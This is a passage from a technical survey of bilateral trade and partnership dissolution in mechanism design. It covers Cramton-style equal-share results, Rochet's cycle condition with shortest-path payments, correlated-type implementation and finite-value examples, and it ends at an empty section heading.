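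Equal shares work for every prior with a positive density, as long as both partners have the same one. The worst-off partner then has the median value. The gains are $\int F(1-F)\,dt$, and the two partners' rents together are $\int (2F-1)(1-F)\,dt$ above the median plus $\int (1-2F)F\,dt$ below it. The difference is

$$\Lambda = \int \min\{F(t),\,1-F(t)\}^2\,dt,$$

which is always positive. Cramton and colleagues prove the same for any number of partners, and they also prove that no partnership with a sole owner passes the test. Any other division of ownership passes for at least some priors. With uniform values the limit on the largest share is loose even in big partnerships, rising from 79% with two partners to 82% with twenty and 88% with two hundred.

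### Bidding for the whole

Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that reallocates the object efficiently whenever any procedure can. With two partners, the higher bidder takes the object and pays the other the difference between the bids. Before the bidding, the partner with the larger share receives a side payment, which is $(2r-1)/4$ in the uniform example. In equilibrium a partner with value $v$ bids $v^2/2$. (With $r = 1$, these are the payments of the symmetrical expected-externality mechanism.)

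Two equal partners with values 0.8 and 0.4 bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the first pays the second 0.24 for a half share worth 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, the payment is only 0.085, and the losing bidder gives up a half share worth 0.4. Partners join willingly because they expect to gain on average, but some will end up worse off.

The side payment depends on the prior, which a court or mediator may not know. Cramton and colleagues therefore studied simpler auctions whose rules don't depend on it. In one, each partner names a price for the whole object, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two prices. With uniform values the equilibrium bid is $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac16$. A partner with value 0.9 is likely to buy and bids lower, about 0.77, while one with value 0.1 is likely to sell and bids higher, about 0.23. A partner with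 value $1/2$ is equally likely to buy or sell and bids $1/2$.

These bids have the same slope as those in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. In that game, the seller's formula lies $1/6$ above the buyer's, so sales with small gains fail. Partners who might either buy or sell use a single formula, so the one with the higher value always wins. But the auction treats both partners as if they owned half, so in the uniform example a partner who owns more than 57.7% may refuse to join.

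Many two-person partnerships have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. With equal shares and uniform values, the partner naming the price does best to name $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac14$, where $v$ is that partner's own value. The wrong partner ends up with the object when the other's value lies between this price and $v$. The clause is therefore inefficient, but the average loss is only $1/96$, or about 6% of the possible gains.

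The work began with the US Federal Communications Commission's plan to allocate licences for mobile-phone networks by lottery. Applicants with equal chances in a lottery are in effect equal partners in the licence. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants would do better to form a cartel, which would be certain to win, and then bid among themselves. Once the lottery has picked a winner, the licence has a sole owner, and no resale procedure can be fully efficient without a subsidy.

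### Partners with different priors

Lundgren (1988), in *Ex Post Efficiency and Individual Rationality in Incentive Compatible Trading Mechanisms*, asked whether the result still holds when the partners' values come from different priors. Lundgren proved that whenever the values share a common range and have positive densities on it, some division of ownership allows efficient trade, though sole ownership never does. One application is a group of power companies that pool their reserve capacity, each of which may turn out to be a net buyer or a net seller.

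In the proof, a small increase in a partner's share makes staying out more attractive to that partner's worst-off type, in proportion to the type's value. Moving a little ownership from the partner whose worst-off type has the higher value to the other partner therefore increases the budget surplus. The surplus is largest when the two worst-off types have equal values. Under sole ownership, one value is at the top of the range and the other is at the bottom.

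When the partners' values have different distributions, the best division can be far from equal. In one of Lundgren's examples, the first partner's value has distribution function $v^4$ and mean 0.8, and the second's has distribution function $v^{1/4}$ and mean 0.2. Efficient trade is feasible only if the first partner owns between 75% and 99% of the object. Lundgren's formula gives a deficit of 0.15 for equal shares, but only 0.01 if the first partner, who will probably want to keep the object, owns all of it.

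The best division also changes if whoever runs the mechanism wants revenue. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, show that equal shares remain optimal when the partners have the same prior, and they use this to explain why fifty-fifty partnerships are popular. When the priors differ enough and revenue has enough weight, the best division can give full ownership to the partner with the lower expected value. They compare this with start-ups whose founders hope to sell to a large company that initially holds no share.

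### Two assets

Many negotiations concern more than one asset, as when two firms bargain over a pair of patents. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two people and two assets, A and B. Each person has a private value for A, for B and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of the values of A and B, and substitutes if it is worth less.

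| | One person owns both | Each person owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Different assets, complements | impossible | possible |
| Different assets, substitutes | possible | impossible |
| Identical assets, complements | impossible | possible |
| Identical assets, substitutes | impossible | possible |

"Possible" here means that efficient trade is implementable for some priors, and "impossible" means that it is implementable for none. For identical assets, "impossible" covers only priors under which the gains from trade are uncertain.

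Suppose two people each own one of two complementary assets. Neither asset can be worth more than 1 on its own, but the pair is almost always worth more than 2 to each person. An organizer could buy each asset for 1, which both owners would accept, and then sell the pair to whoever values it more, at a price equal to the other person's value. That price usually exceeds 2, so the organizer usually makes a profit. The organizer loses money when the price is below 2, but the profits cover these losses if such cases are rare enough.

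The result is the opposite when each person owns one of two substitute assets. If an asset's value did not depend on owning the other, the two people would face two ordinary sales, A in one direction and B in the other, each with its own deficit. When the assets are substitutes, someone who already owns one will pay less for the other, which makes efficient trade even harder to achieve.

This is consistent with the 1987 result, because two people who own one asset each are equal partners only when the assets are identical. Efficient trade is possible in that case. A person who values their own unit highly also values the other's highly, and so is a likely buyer. When the assets differ, someone may value their own highly and have no use for the other's. That person can only be a seller, and the worst-off type moves back from the middle of the range to the extreme.

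The possibility result for substitutes with a single owner depends on the unusual assumption that owning both assets can be worse than owning one. In Figueroa and Skreta's example, B alone is worth about 0.9 to the owner, but the pair is worth about 0.01, so the owner would be glad to get rid of A, which is worth about 0.2 to the other person. A patent with high maintenance fees or a business loaded with debt might be an example of such an asset. Figueroa and Skreta acknowledge that the result would disappear if the owner could discard A at no cost. Their result for complements in separate hands doesn't need this assumption, so it is more useful.

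### Is ownership the cause?

On one reading of the 1987 result, the impossibility comes from who owns the object and has little to do with private information. The uniform example gives this some support, because the deficit turns into a surplus as $r$ falls from 1 to $1/2$, while the values, the priors and the possible gains stay the same. Moldovanu, in *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, likewise names unequal endowments as the main obstacle when values are private.

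Initial ownership also appears to have lasting effects. Loertscher and Wasser cite a study of frontier land in Georgia in which original plot size predicted farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years. Private information is only one possible reason, since legal costs and disputed titles can also keep land from changing hands.

Ownership matters only when it is uncertain who values the object more. If one person's value certainly exceeds the other's, a fixed price works for any division of the shares. Lundgren's example shows that equal shares can fail when sole ownership would nearly succeed.

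Segal and Whinston give a more exact diagnosis in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*. They prove that, in a wide class of settings, efficient bargaining is impossible when each side has a possible value at which the outcome without an agreement is already efficient, whatever the other side's value. In the uniform example, these values are 0 for the buyer and 1 for the seller. Equal partners in a single object have no such values, because leaving the object split between two people with different values is never efficient.

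The same test helps explain the results for two assets, A and B. Suppose both people's values have the same upper limits, and one person owns A, values it at the maximum and has no use for B. If the assets are substitutes, that person should keep A, and B should stay with its current owner. If they are complements, the other person may value the pair so highly that A should go to them.

Segal and Whinston also use the test to show that some ways of dividing rights still don't allow efficient trade without a subsidy. Suppose one person owns the object but the other may take it for a payment of $1/2$, as when the law lets a firm pollute if it compensates the victim. In the uniform example, the other person would take the object whenever they valued it at more than $1/2$. Its average value to whoever held it would then be $5/8$, compared with $2/3$ under the efficient rule. The smallest subsidy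 that makes efficient trade possible equals the difference, $1/24$, which is a quarter of the subsidy under sole ownership. An owner with value $1/2$ loses nothing by letting the other person decide, and if the other person's value is 0 or 1, they always make the efficient decision, so both sides again have a type with nothing to gain from bargaining. If the price of the option is close to 0 or 1, the second-best gains are even lower than under sole ownership.

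Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, model bargaining power as the weight that a mechanism gives to each partner's payoff. When the ranges of the partners' values overlap, efficiency requires equal weights as well as a suitable division of ownership. A partner with more power will give up some worthwhile trades to get better terms on the rest.

The result also requires a designer who can deal directly with both partners. According to *Delegated Contracting* (2025), no partnership can reallocate its asset efficiently if the designer must work through one partner, who then contracts with the other. In the uniform example, the partner in the middle would have an expected payoff of $v^2/2$ from taking part and $rv$ from staying out, and so would refuse whenever $v$ was below $2r$.

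### Settling the shares in time

A seller who knows what the object is worth to them cannot get around the 1983 theorem by first selling half of it. If the seller and buyer could always agree on that sale, they could then play the bidding game for equal partners. Together, the two steps would bring about every worthwhile sale voluntarily and without a subsidy, which the theorem shows is impossible. The parties must therefore agree on a favourable division of ownership before they learn their values, or receive it in some other way, such as through a will.

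Parties who can sign a contract that early may not need to divide ownership, because they can commit to the expected-externality mechanism instead. Le and colleagues extend their result on early commitment to partners with the same prior. For any initial shares, a mechanism can then reallocate the object efficiently, with honesty as a dominant strategy and no deficit.

Shared ownership is therefore most useful when people can divide an asset early but cannot commit to a separation procedure. For example, founders of a firm can register their shares on the first day. An agreement that also fixed the payments for a future separation would have to describe, years in advance, their uncertainty about how much each other values the firm, and it would have to be enforceable against a partner who came to dislike its terms.

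Efficient trade is sometimes possible if one side commits before learning its value. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, show that this works when the buyer already knows their value and the seller, who owns the whole object, does not yet know theirs. In the uniform example, the expected-externality mechanism achieves this if the seller also pays the buyer a lump sum of $1/3$. The buyer's expected payoff is then $b^2/2$, which is never negative. The seller's is $(1-s)^2/2 - 1/6$, which averages zero, so a seller who does not yet know $s$ is just willing to sign. Once they learn $s$, sellers with values above about 0.42 would rather withdraw.

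## Cycle conditions on misreports, 1987 to 2023

The monotonicity conditions in the 1983 theorem compare two types of the same trader at a time. Comparing pairs is enough when one number describes a trader, but it may not be enough when a type has several parts, such as separate values for two patents. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasi-linear context* (1987) gave a test that works for any set of types. The test requires no densities or slopes, and it turns the search for payments into a problem about routes through a graph.

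### Rochet's graph

Take one trader and fix the other's report. Draw a point for each type the trader might have, and an arrow from each point to every other. The arrow from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ represents type $\theta$ reporting $\theta'$. Its length is the value that type $\theta$ gives up by doing so, leaving money aside:

$$\ell(\theta,\theta') = v(\theta,\theta) - v(\theta,\theta').$$

Here $v(\theta,\theta')$ is the value to type $\theta$ of the allocation for report $\theta'$. A negative length means that type $\theta$ would prefer the other allocation if both were free.

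Let $p(\theta)$ be the payment that goes with report $\theta$. Type $\theta$ has no reason to report $\theta'$ if

$$p(\theta) - p(\theta') \ \le\ \ell(\theta,\theta'),$$

so the length of an arrow is the largest premium that a type will pay for its own allocation. Rochet's theorem is that payments satisfying all these inequalities exist if and only if no cycle, meaning no closed chain of arrows, has a negative total length.

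If the honesty conditions hold, adding them around a cycle cancels the payments on the left-hand side, so the lengths must add up to at least zero. For the converse, pick any type $\theta_0$ and let the payment $p(\theta)$ be the length of the shortest path from $\theta$ to $\theta_0$. This length exists because, without negative cycles, repeating a type never shortens a path. (With infinitely many types, $p(\theta)$ is the greatest lower bound of the path lengths.) Going from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and then taking the shortest path to $\theta_0$ gives a path of length $\ell(\theta,\theta') + p(\theta')$. The shortest path from $\theta$ cannot be longer, so $p(\theta) \le \ell(\theta,\theta') + p(\theta')$, which is the honesty condition.

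The theorem can also be explained without graphs. Suppose there is one trader of each type, and each holds the allocation the rule assigns to that type. The cycle condition holds if no group of traders can raise its total value by forming a circle and having each member take the next one's allocation. If a group could, then at any prices at least one member would prefer the next member's allocation to their own. Mathematicians call this condition cyclic monotonicity, a term R. T. Rockafellar introduced in 1966 in work on convex functions.

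Rochet's version concerns dominant strategies, so it requires a separate graph for every report the other trader might make. Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* (2007), proved the Bayesian version for independent types. Each trader then has a single graph, whose edge lengths are averages over the other trader's types. The proof is the same because, when types are independent, a trader's expected payment depends only on the trader's report, so the payments still cancel around a cycle.

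### One number per trader

A buyer with value $b$ who reports $b'$ gets the object with probability $x_B(b')$, so

$$\ell(b,b') = b\,[x_B(b) - x_B(b')].$$

For a cycle $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n$ that returns to $b_{n+1} = b_1$, the condition is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} b_k\,[x_B(b_k) - x_B(b_{k+1})] \ \ge\ 0.$$

With only two types, the sum is $(b_1-b_2)\,[x_B(b_1)-x_B(b_2)]$. It is nonnegative if the buyer with the higher value is at least as likely to trade, which is the first condition of the 1983 theorem. The general name for the two-type test is weak monotonicity.

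For a buyer of a single object, weak monotonicity implies every longer cycle condition. The inequality above is equivalent to

$$\sum_k b_k\,x_B(b_k) \ \ge\ \sum_k b_k\,x_B(b_{k+1}).$$

Both sides of the condition multiply the same values by the same probabilities, but pair them differently. By the rearrangement inequality, the total is largest when the highest value is paired with the highest probability, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. An increasing $x_B$ produces that pairing. In the uniform example, the efficient rule lets buyers with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 trade with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the total is 1.10. If the buyer with value 0.2 reports 0.5, the buyer with value 0.5 reports 0.9, and the buyer with value 0.9 reports 0.2, the total falls to 0.73.

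The same reasoning covers the seller, for whom the lengths are $s\,[x_S(s') - x_S(s)]$ and the chance of a sale must decrease with $s$.

### When longer cycles matter

The two tests can give different results with only three types and three allocations. For example, suppose each type values its own allocation at 0, the next type's at 1 and the previous type's at −2.

| | A's allocation | B's allocation | C's allocation |
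|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Type B | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Type C | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Every pair of types satisfies the cycle condition. If A and B swapped allocations, A would gain 1 and B would lose 2, for a total loss of 1, and the same pattern holds for the other two pairs. But if each type takes the next one's allocation, all three gain 1, so the cycle from A to B to C and back to A has a length of −3. No payments can prevent these misreports, because B would have to pay at least 1 more than A, C at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C.

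Real types are rarely this far apart, and including the types between them can make the simpler two-type test, weak monotonicity, sufficient again. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that weak monotonicity is enough for dominant-strategy implementation if the rule has finitely many outcomes and the set of types is convex, meaning that it contains every type between any two of its members. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, show that the test is enough for rules without lotteries. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, describe convex sets of types as the boundary between problems where the test is enough and problems that need the full cycle condition. Kartik and Kleiner (2026), in *Convex Choice*, extend Saks and Yu's result to preferences for which, given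 any list of options, the types that choose the same option form a convex set.

These results do not carry over to Bayesian incentive compatibility. Averaging over the other trader's reports turns a few definite outcomes into a continuum of probabilities, and Müller and colleagues show that weak monotonicity is then too weak when types have several dimensions. Suppose a buyer values two objects at $t_1$ and $t_2$, each between 0 and 1, and gets them with probabilities

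$$q_1 = \frac{1+t_1-t_2}{2}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{t_1+t_2}{2}.$$

The rule is weakly monotone because any two types would together lose by swapping allocations, but it is not implementable. As in the 1983 theorem, implementation would require the buyer's payoff to rise with $t_1$ at the rate $q_1$ and with $t_2$ at the rate $q_2$. Going from values $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by raising $t_1$ first would then add $\tfrac34 + \tfrac34 = 1.5$ to the payoff, while raising $t_2$ first would add only $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$. The increase must be the same in either order, so no payments can implement the rule.

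The graph leads to the same conclusion, since a cycle through the four corners of the square of types and the midpoints of its sides, starting at $(0,0)$ and raising $t_2$ first, has a total length of $-\tfrac12$. The missing requirement is path independence, meaning that the payoff difference between two types must be the same along every route. Müller and colleagues prove that, for convex sets of types and values that are linear in the type, weak monotonicity and path independence together are necessary and sufficient. When each trader's type is a single number, there is only one route between two values, so path independence holds automatically.

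### Shortest paths as payments

Rochet's theorem determines whether honest reporting is possible. We can include participation by adding a point to the buyer's graph for staying out, where the buyer neither gets the object nor pays. A buyer with value $b$ who stays out gives up $b\,x_B(b)$, so the arrow from $b$ to this point has that length. The buyer is willing to take part if the payment is no larger than this amount. No arrows lead away from the point, since someone who stays out makes no report.

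Adding the inequalities along any path from $b$ to staying out shows that the buyer's expected payment cannot exceed the length of the path. The length of the shortest path is therefore an upper limit, and by the argument in Rochet's proof, an organizer can charge every type exactly its limit without violating any of the constraints.

Suppose the buyer's possible values are $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_n$, none of them negative. An arrow that skips a value is never a shortcut. For example, the direct arrow from $b_3$ to $b_1$ exceeds the route through $b_2$ by

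$$(b_3-b_2)\,[x_B(b_2)-x_B(b_1)],$$

which is at least zero for an increasing $x_B$. The shortest path therefore goes down one value at a time and leaves from $b_1$. Its length is

$$\bar P_B(b_k) = b_1x_B(b_1) + \sum_{j=2}^{k} b_j\,[x_B(b_j)-x_B(b_{j-1})] = b_k\,x_B(b_k) - \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(b_{j+1}-b_j)\,x_B(b_j).$$

The last sum is the buyer's information rent, added up in steps between values rather than integrated as in the 1983 theorem. At these payments, a buyer with the lowest value is indifferent between taking part and staying out, and a buyer with any higher value is indifferent between reporting it truthfully and reporting the next lower value.

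What the seller pays is minus what the seller receives, so the shortest path in the seller's graph gives the least the seller must receive. With possible values $s_1 < \dots < s_m$, this path goes up one value at a time and leaves from $s_m$:

$$\underline P_S(s_k) = s_m x_S(s_m) + \sum_{j=k}^{m-1} s_j\,[x_S(s_j)-x_S(s_{j+1})] = s_k\,x_S(s_k) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{m}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,x_S(s_j).$$

The budget condition compares the two expected path lengths:

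$$\mathbb{E}[\bar P_B(b)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\underline P_S(s)].$$

With positive densities, the difference between the two sides is $\Lambda(x)$.

In a small example, the buyer's value is 0.2, 0.6 or 1 and the seller's is 0, 0.4 or 0.8, with all values equally likely. The payments under the efficient rule are as follows.

| Buyer's value | Chance of trade | Most the buyer pays | Seller's value | Chance of trade | Least the seller receives |
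|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.267 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Average | | 0.311 | Average | | 0.356 |

For instance, a buyer with value 0.6 pays $0.6 \times \tfrac13$ for the step down to 0.2 and $0.2 \times \tfrac13$ for the step out. The buyer's payments fall short of the seller's receipts by 0.044, so efficient trade needs a subsidy of that size. The expected gains from trade are 0.311, so the subsidy is about a seventh of them. When both values are uniform on $[0,1]$, the subsidy equals the expected gains.

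Kos and Messner (2008), in *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, develop this approach for any set of types. They find the largest and smallest incentive-compatible payments that keep a chosen type's payment fixed. The two coincide exactly when the allocation rule determines all payments up to a constant, as it does when values fill an interval. When values come from a finite list, the payments of buyers with neighbouring values can differ by any amount between the lower value and the higher value, each multiplied by the increase in the chance of trade.

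This slack affects the budget. In the example, an organizer who kept the lowest-value buyer's payment at 0.067 but used the smallest differences would collect only 0.178 on average, leaving a shortfall of 0.178, four times the minimum. Showing that a rule is not implementable therefore requires checking the largest payments. If the buyer's possible values form two intervals with a gap between them, the largest payment rises across the gap by the increase in the chance of trade times the value at the gap's upper end.

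Kos and Messner prove that, for independent types, a rule is implementable with voluntary participation and pointwise balance if and only if the largest payments leave no expected deficit. They assume that each participant has a type that gains least from taking part under these payments. In trade between a buyer and a seller, the lowest-value buyer and the highest-value seller always gain least.

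The graph also covers shared ownership. A partner with share $r$ who stays out keeps something worth $rv$, so the arrow from value $v$ to staying out has length $v\,[x(v)-r]$, where $x(v)$ is the partner's chance of getting the whole object. Extending a path to a lower type shortens it only if that type's chance still exceeds $r$, and extending it to a higher type shortens it only if that type's chance is still below $r$. The shortest paths therefore run from both ends of the range towards the type whose chance is closest to $r$, which Cramton and colleagues had identified as the worst-off type.

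### Bets on the other trader's value

If the values are correlated, the payments no longer cancel around a cycle. Payments can depend on both reports, and a buyer with a high value may expect a different report from the seller than a buyer with a low value does. The two buyers then have different expected payments even if they make the same report.

Kuang, Liu and Wu (2023), in *Generic Bayesian Implementability and Flows*, sort each trader's types into classes with identical beliefs about the other trader. They prove that a rule is Bayesian incentive compatible for some payments if and only if the cycle condition holds within each class. Under independence, all of a trader's types have the same beliefs and form a single class, which gives the result of Müller and colleagues. If no two types of a trader share the same beliefs, each class has one member, so there are no cycles to check and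 every allocation rule satisfies the condition.

In one of their examples, each trader can be a high, medium or low type. The first trader's medium and low types think the second trader's three types are equally likely, while the first trader's high type assigns them probabilities of 60%, 0% and 40%. Only cycles between the medium and low types then constrain the treatment of the first trader.

When the two traders' values are correlated, a trader's report is also a prediction of the other trader's report, and an organizer can pay for accurate predictions. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 2, and the organizer wants to sell only to a buyer with value 1. With independent values this is impossible, because the cycle between the two reports has length −1. Now suppose a buyer with value 2 thinks the seller's value is high with probability 60%, while a buyer with value 1 thinks the probability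 is 40%. The organizer sells the object for 1.5 to a buyer who reports 1 and adds a bet to each report. A buyer who reports 2 wins 2.5 if the seller reports a high value and loses 2.5 if the seller reports a low one. A buyer who reports 1 gets the opposite bet.

| | Reports 1 | Reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 1 | $1 - 1.5 + 0.5 = 0$ | $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ |
| Buyer with value 2 | $2 - 1.5 - 0.5 = 0$ | $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ |

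Both buyers now do strictly better by reporting honestly. Each expects to win 0.5 on the bet that matches their own belief and to lose 0.5 on the other, and this difference outweighs anything they could gain through the allocation by misreporting. The closer the beliefs are, the larger the bets must be. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the bets would have to be ten times as large, at 25, for an object worth at most 2.

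With more types, the proof that suitable bets exist uses the duality theorem of linear programming. If no such bets existed, one could put weights on the misreports so that each type's belief equals a weighted average of the beliefs of the types posing as it. Each belief is a list of probabilities, and some type's list has the largest sum of squares. No average of different beliefs has a sum that large, so only types with the same belief can be posing as this type. Setting these types aside and repeating the argument rules out weights on any misreport between types with different beliefs.

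Joint distributions under which two types share the same belief have measure zero. Kuang and colleagues conclude that, for almost every joint distribution, any allocation rule can be made Bayesian incentive compatible with suitable payments. They note that this assumes an organizer with unlimited funds and that their theorem gives no information about the size of the payments. The organizer must also know the traders' beliefs, although the traders need not share a common prior. The theorem does not settle whether traders with correlated types can trade efficiently with a balanced budget and voluntary participation.

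The same idea has uses outside trade. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying reviewers according to how well each one's report predicts another's. Kuang and colleagues extend the method to cases where some reports are more burdensome to give than others. For example, a referee may find it more work to ask for a revision than to reject a paper. Payments can offset the temptation to reject, as long as referees with different opinions also have different beliefs about the other referees.

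### From average honesty to dominant strategies

With independent values, dominant strategies require the cycle condition to hold for every report of the other trader, while the Bayesian version requires it only on average. For a single object, dominant strategies therefore require $x(s,b)$ to increase in $b$ for every $s$ and decrease in $s$ for every $b$. In the uniform example, the rule that transfers the object when $b$ exceeds $s$ by less than $1/2$ meets the averaged conditions but not the dominant-strategy ones.

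The equivalence theorem of Gershkov and colleagues nonetheless provides a dominant-strategy counterpart for every Bayesian mechanism. It does so by changing the allocation rule while keeping the averages. For four pairs of values, the rule just mentioned gives these probabilities of trade:

| | Buyer's value 0.6 | Buyer's value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's value 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller's value 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

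The top row decreases when it should increase. Since the averages increase, another row must offset this decrease, as the bottom row does here. Replacing each 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and each 0 with $\varepsilon$ leaves every row and column total unchanged and reduces the sum of the squared probabilities. A similar change is possible whenever a row or column changes in the wrong direction. The rule with the smallest sum of squares among all rules with the same averages therefore has no such rows or columns. Gershkov and colleagues use this rule.

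In this example, a simple formula also gives a suitable rule:

$$x(s,b) = \tfrac83\,\min\{b,\tfrac12\}\,\min\{1-s,\tfrac12\}.$$

Its interim probabilities are the same as before, so the expected gains are still $1/12$, but the trades are different. A seller with value 0.2 now sells with probability $2/3$ to a buyer with value 0.6 or 0.9. A seller with value 0.7 sells to either buyer with probability 0.4, even though the buyer with value 0.6 values the object less than the seller does.

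The counterpart can also satisfy a stronger participation condition. If every trader's expected gain in the original mechanism is at least zero, the counterpart's payments can be set so that no trader loses, whatever the other reports. The counterpart preserves the interim probabilities of trade because a sale has only two possible outcomes. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, show by example that this may not be possible with three outcomes. The 2013 theorem still holds with three because it guarantees only the same payoffs and expected surplus.

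The equivalence can fail when types have several dimensions. Gershkov and colleagues give an example with two bidders and two identical units. Each bidder values the first and second units at 1 and 1, 2 and 1, or 5 and 3. The best Bayesian mechanism earns the seller about 4.24 on average, and the best dominant-strategy mechanism earns about 4.22. The Bayesian mechanism's allocation rule meets the averaged cycle conditions but violates one of Rochet's conditions when the other bidder has the lowest type.

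Even with one buyer and one seller, the theorem preserves the budget only in expectation. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, the traders can use the payment $P_B(b) + P_S(s) - \mathbb{E}[P_S(s)]$ and need no banker. Truthful reporting is then optimal on average, but the payment rises with the buyer's report even among reports that all lead to a sale. A buyer who knew $s$ would therefore give the lowest report that still led to a sale.

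*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives an inequality that shows how much dominant strategies restrict the allocation when there is no banker. If honesty is a dominant strategy, nobody ever loses and the budget never runs a deficit, then for every pair with $s \le b$,

$$\int_s^b x(s,z)\,dz + \int_s^b x(z,b)\,dz \ \le\ (b-s)\,x(s,b).$$

The first integral is the rent of a buyer with value $b$ who faces a seller with value $s$, measured relative to the rent of a buyer who values the object at $s$. The second is the corresponding rent of the seller. The sum of the two rents cannot exceed the gain from trade on the right-hand side. This restricts the budget for each pair of values, whereas $\Lambda(x) \ge 0$ restricts it only on average.

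The efficient rule violates the inequality for every pair with $b > s$, since the left side is twice the right. In the uniform example, the second-best rule allows trade only when $b-s \ge \tfrac14$. It violates the inequality whenever $b-s$ exceeds $\tfrac12$, which is exactly when the banker loses money on a sale. With a posted price $p$, the two rents are $b-p$ and $p-s$ for every pair that trades, and they add up to the gain from trade.

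Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem shows that only posted prices satisfy both dominant strategies and pointwise balance, and Čopič and Ponsatí reach the same conclusion for risk-neutral traders. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, prove that posted prices remain optimal for the traders, for any distributions of the two values, even if the mechanism may collect more from the buyer than it pays the seller. Their result assumes that no pair of reports produces a deficit and that the traders lose any money left over.

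## When values come from a finite list, 1983 to 2026

Right after their impossibility theorem, Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which efficient trade is possible. The seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. The two ranges overlap between 1 and 3, yet a fixed price of 2 is efficient. A sale is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and both then accept that price. A seller with value 4 or a buyer with value 0 turns it down.

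The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that every value in each range has a positive density. The large gaps between the possible values here reduce the information rents.

### How gaps reduce the rents

When the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a buyer with value 3 can lie only by claiming 0, and would then never get the object. This buyer therefore needs no rent, and neither does the seller with value 1. An organizer could charge the buyer 3, pay the seller 1 and keep the entire gain. If every value between 0 and 3 were possible, a buyer with value 3 could claim 2.9, a buyer with value 2.9 could claim 2.8, and so on, and each step would add to the rent.

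In the shortest-path formulas, each gap between neighboring values adds to the buyer's rent the gap's width times the chance of trade at its lower end. If values filled the gap continuously, the chance of trade would rise across it, which would increase the rent.

### Two values on each side

Usually a fixed price is not enough. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's is 0 or 2. Every pair should trade except a buyer with value 1 and a seller with value 2. No single price achieves this, because a buyer with value 1 will pay at most 1 and a seller with value 2 will accept no less than 2.

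Let $\beta$ be the chance that the buyer's value is 3 and $y$ the chance that the seller's is 0. Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value 1 trades with probability $y$ and so will pay at most $y$ on average. A buyer with value 3 always trades, but could claim a value of 1 and gain $2y$, and so will pay at most $3-2y$. A seller with value 2 sells with probability $\beta$ and must receive $2\beta$. A seller with value 0 could claim to be that seller, and so must also receive at least $2\beta$. Efficient trade is therefore possible without a subsidy if and only if

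$$(1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,(3-2y) \ \ge\ 2\beta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta + y \ \ge\ 3\beta y.$$

The gains from trade are $\beta + y + \beta y$ and the rents are $4\beta y$. The rents are largest relative to the gains when both traders are likely to have the values most favourable to a sale.

With $\beta = y = 1/2$, the buyer can pay 1.25 on average and the seller needs only 1. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, gives suitable prices for the same example with all values higher by 1. Subtracting 1 from those prices gives a price of 1 when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 1, 2 when they are 2 and 3, and 1.5 when they are 0 and 3. Nobody pays anything without a sale, and no honest trader ever loses. A buyer with value 3 expects to gain 1.25 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming a value of 1. A seller with value 0 also expects to gain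 1.25 by telling the truth, and 1 by claiming a value of 2.

With $\beta = y = 0.8$, the buyer can pay at most 1.28 and the seller needs 1.60, so efficient trade requires a subsidy of 0.32. Under the best rule without a subsidy, a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1 trade with probability 5/7, and every other worthwhile sale goes through. This rule achieves 98% of the first-best gains.

In the feasible case, honesty is optimal only on average over the other trader's possible values. Othman and Sandholm, in *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (2009), show that requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy would make efficient trade impossible here whatever the probabilities, as long as all four values can occur. The argument assumes that no trader may ever lose. When the seller's value is 0, both types of buyer get the object, so they must pay the same price,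 which cannot exceed 1. When the buyer's value is 3, both types of seller sell, so they must receive the same price, which cannot be below 2. When the values are 0 and 3, the organizer therefore collects at most 1 and pays out at least 2. The 1983 example has no such problem, because a posted price makes honesty a dominant strategy.

When each side has only two possible values, the losses can exceed 2%. Schottmüller searched a fine grid of such priors and found that the second best was always at least 89.2% of the first best. In the worst case, the seller's value is 0 with probability 4% and 0.99 otherwise, while the buyer's is 1 with probability 4% and 0.01 otherwise. Nearly all the worthwhile sales create a gain of only 0.01, but each of these sales reduces the budget surplus by about 0.03.

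### How often efficient trade is possible

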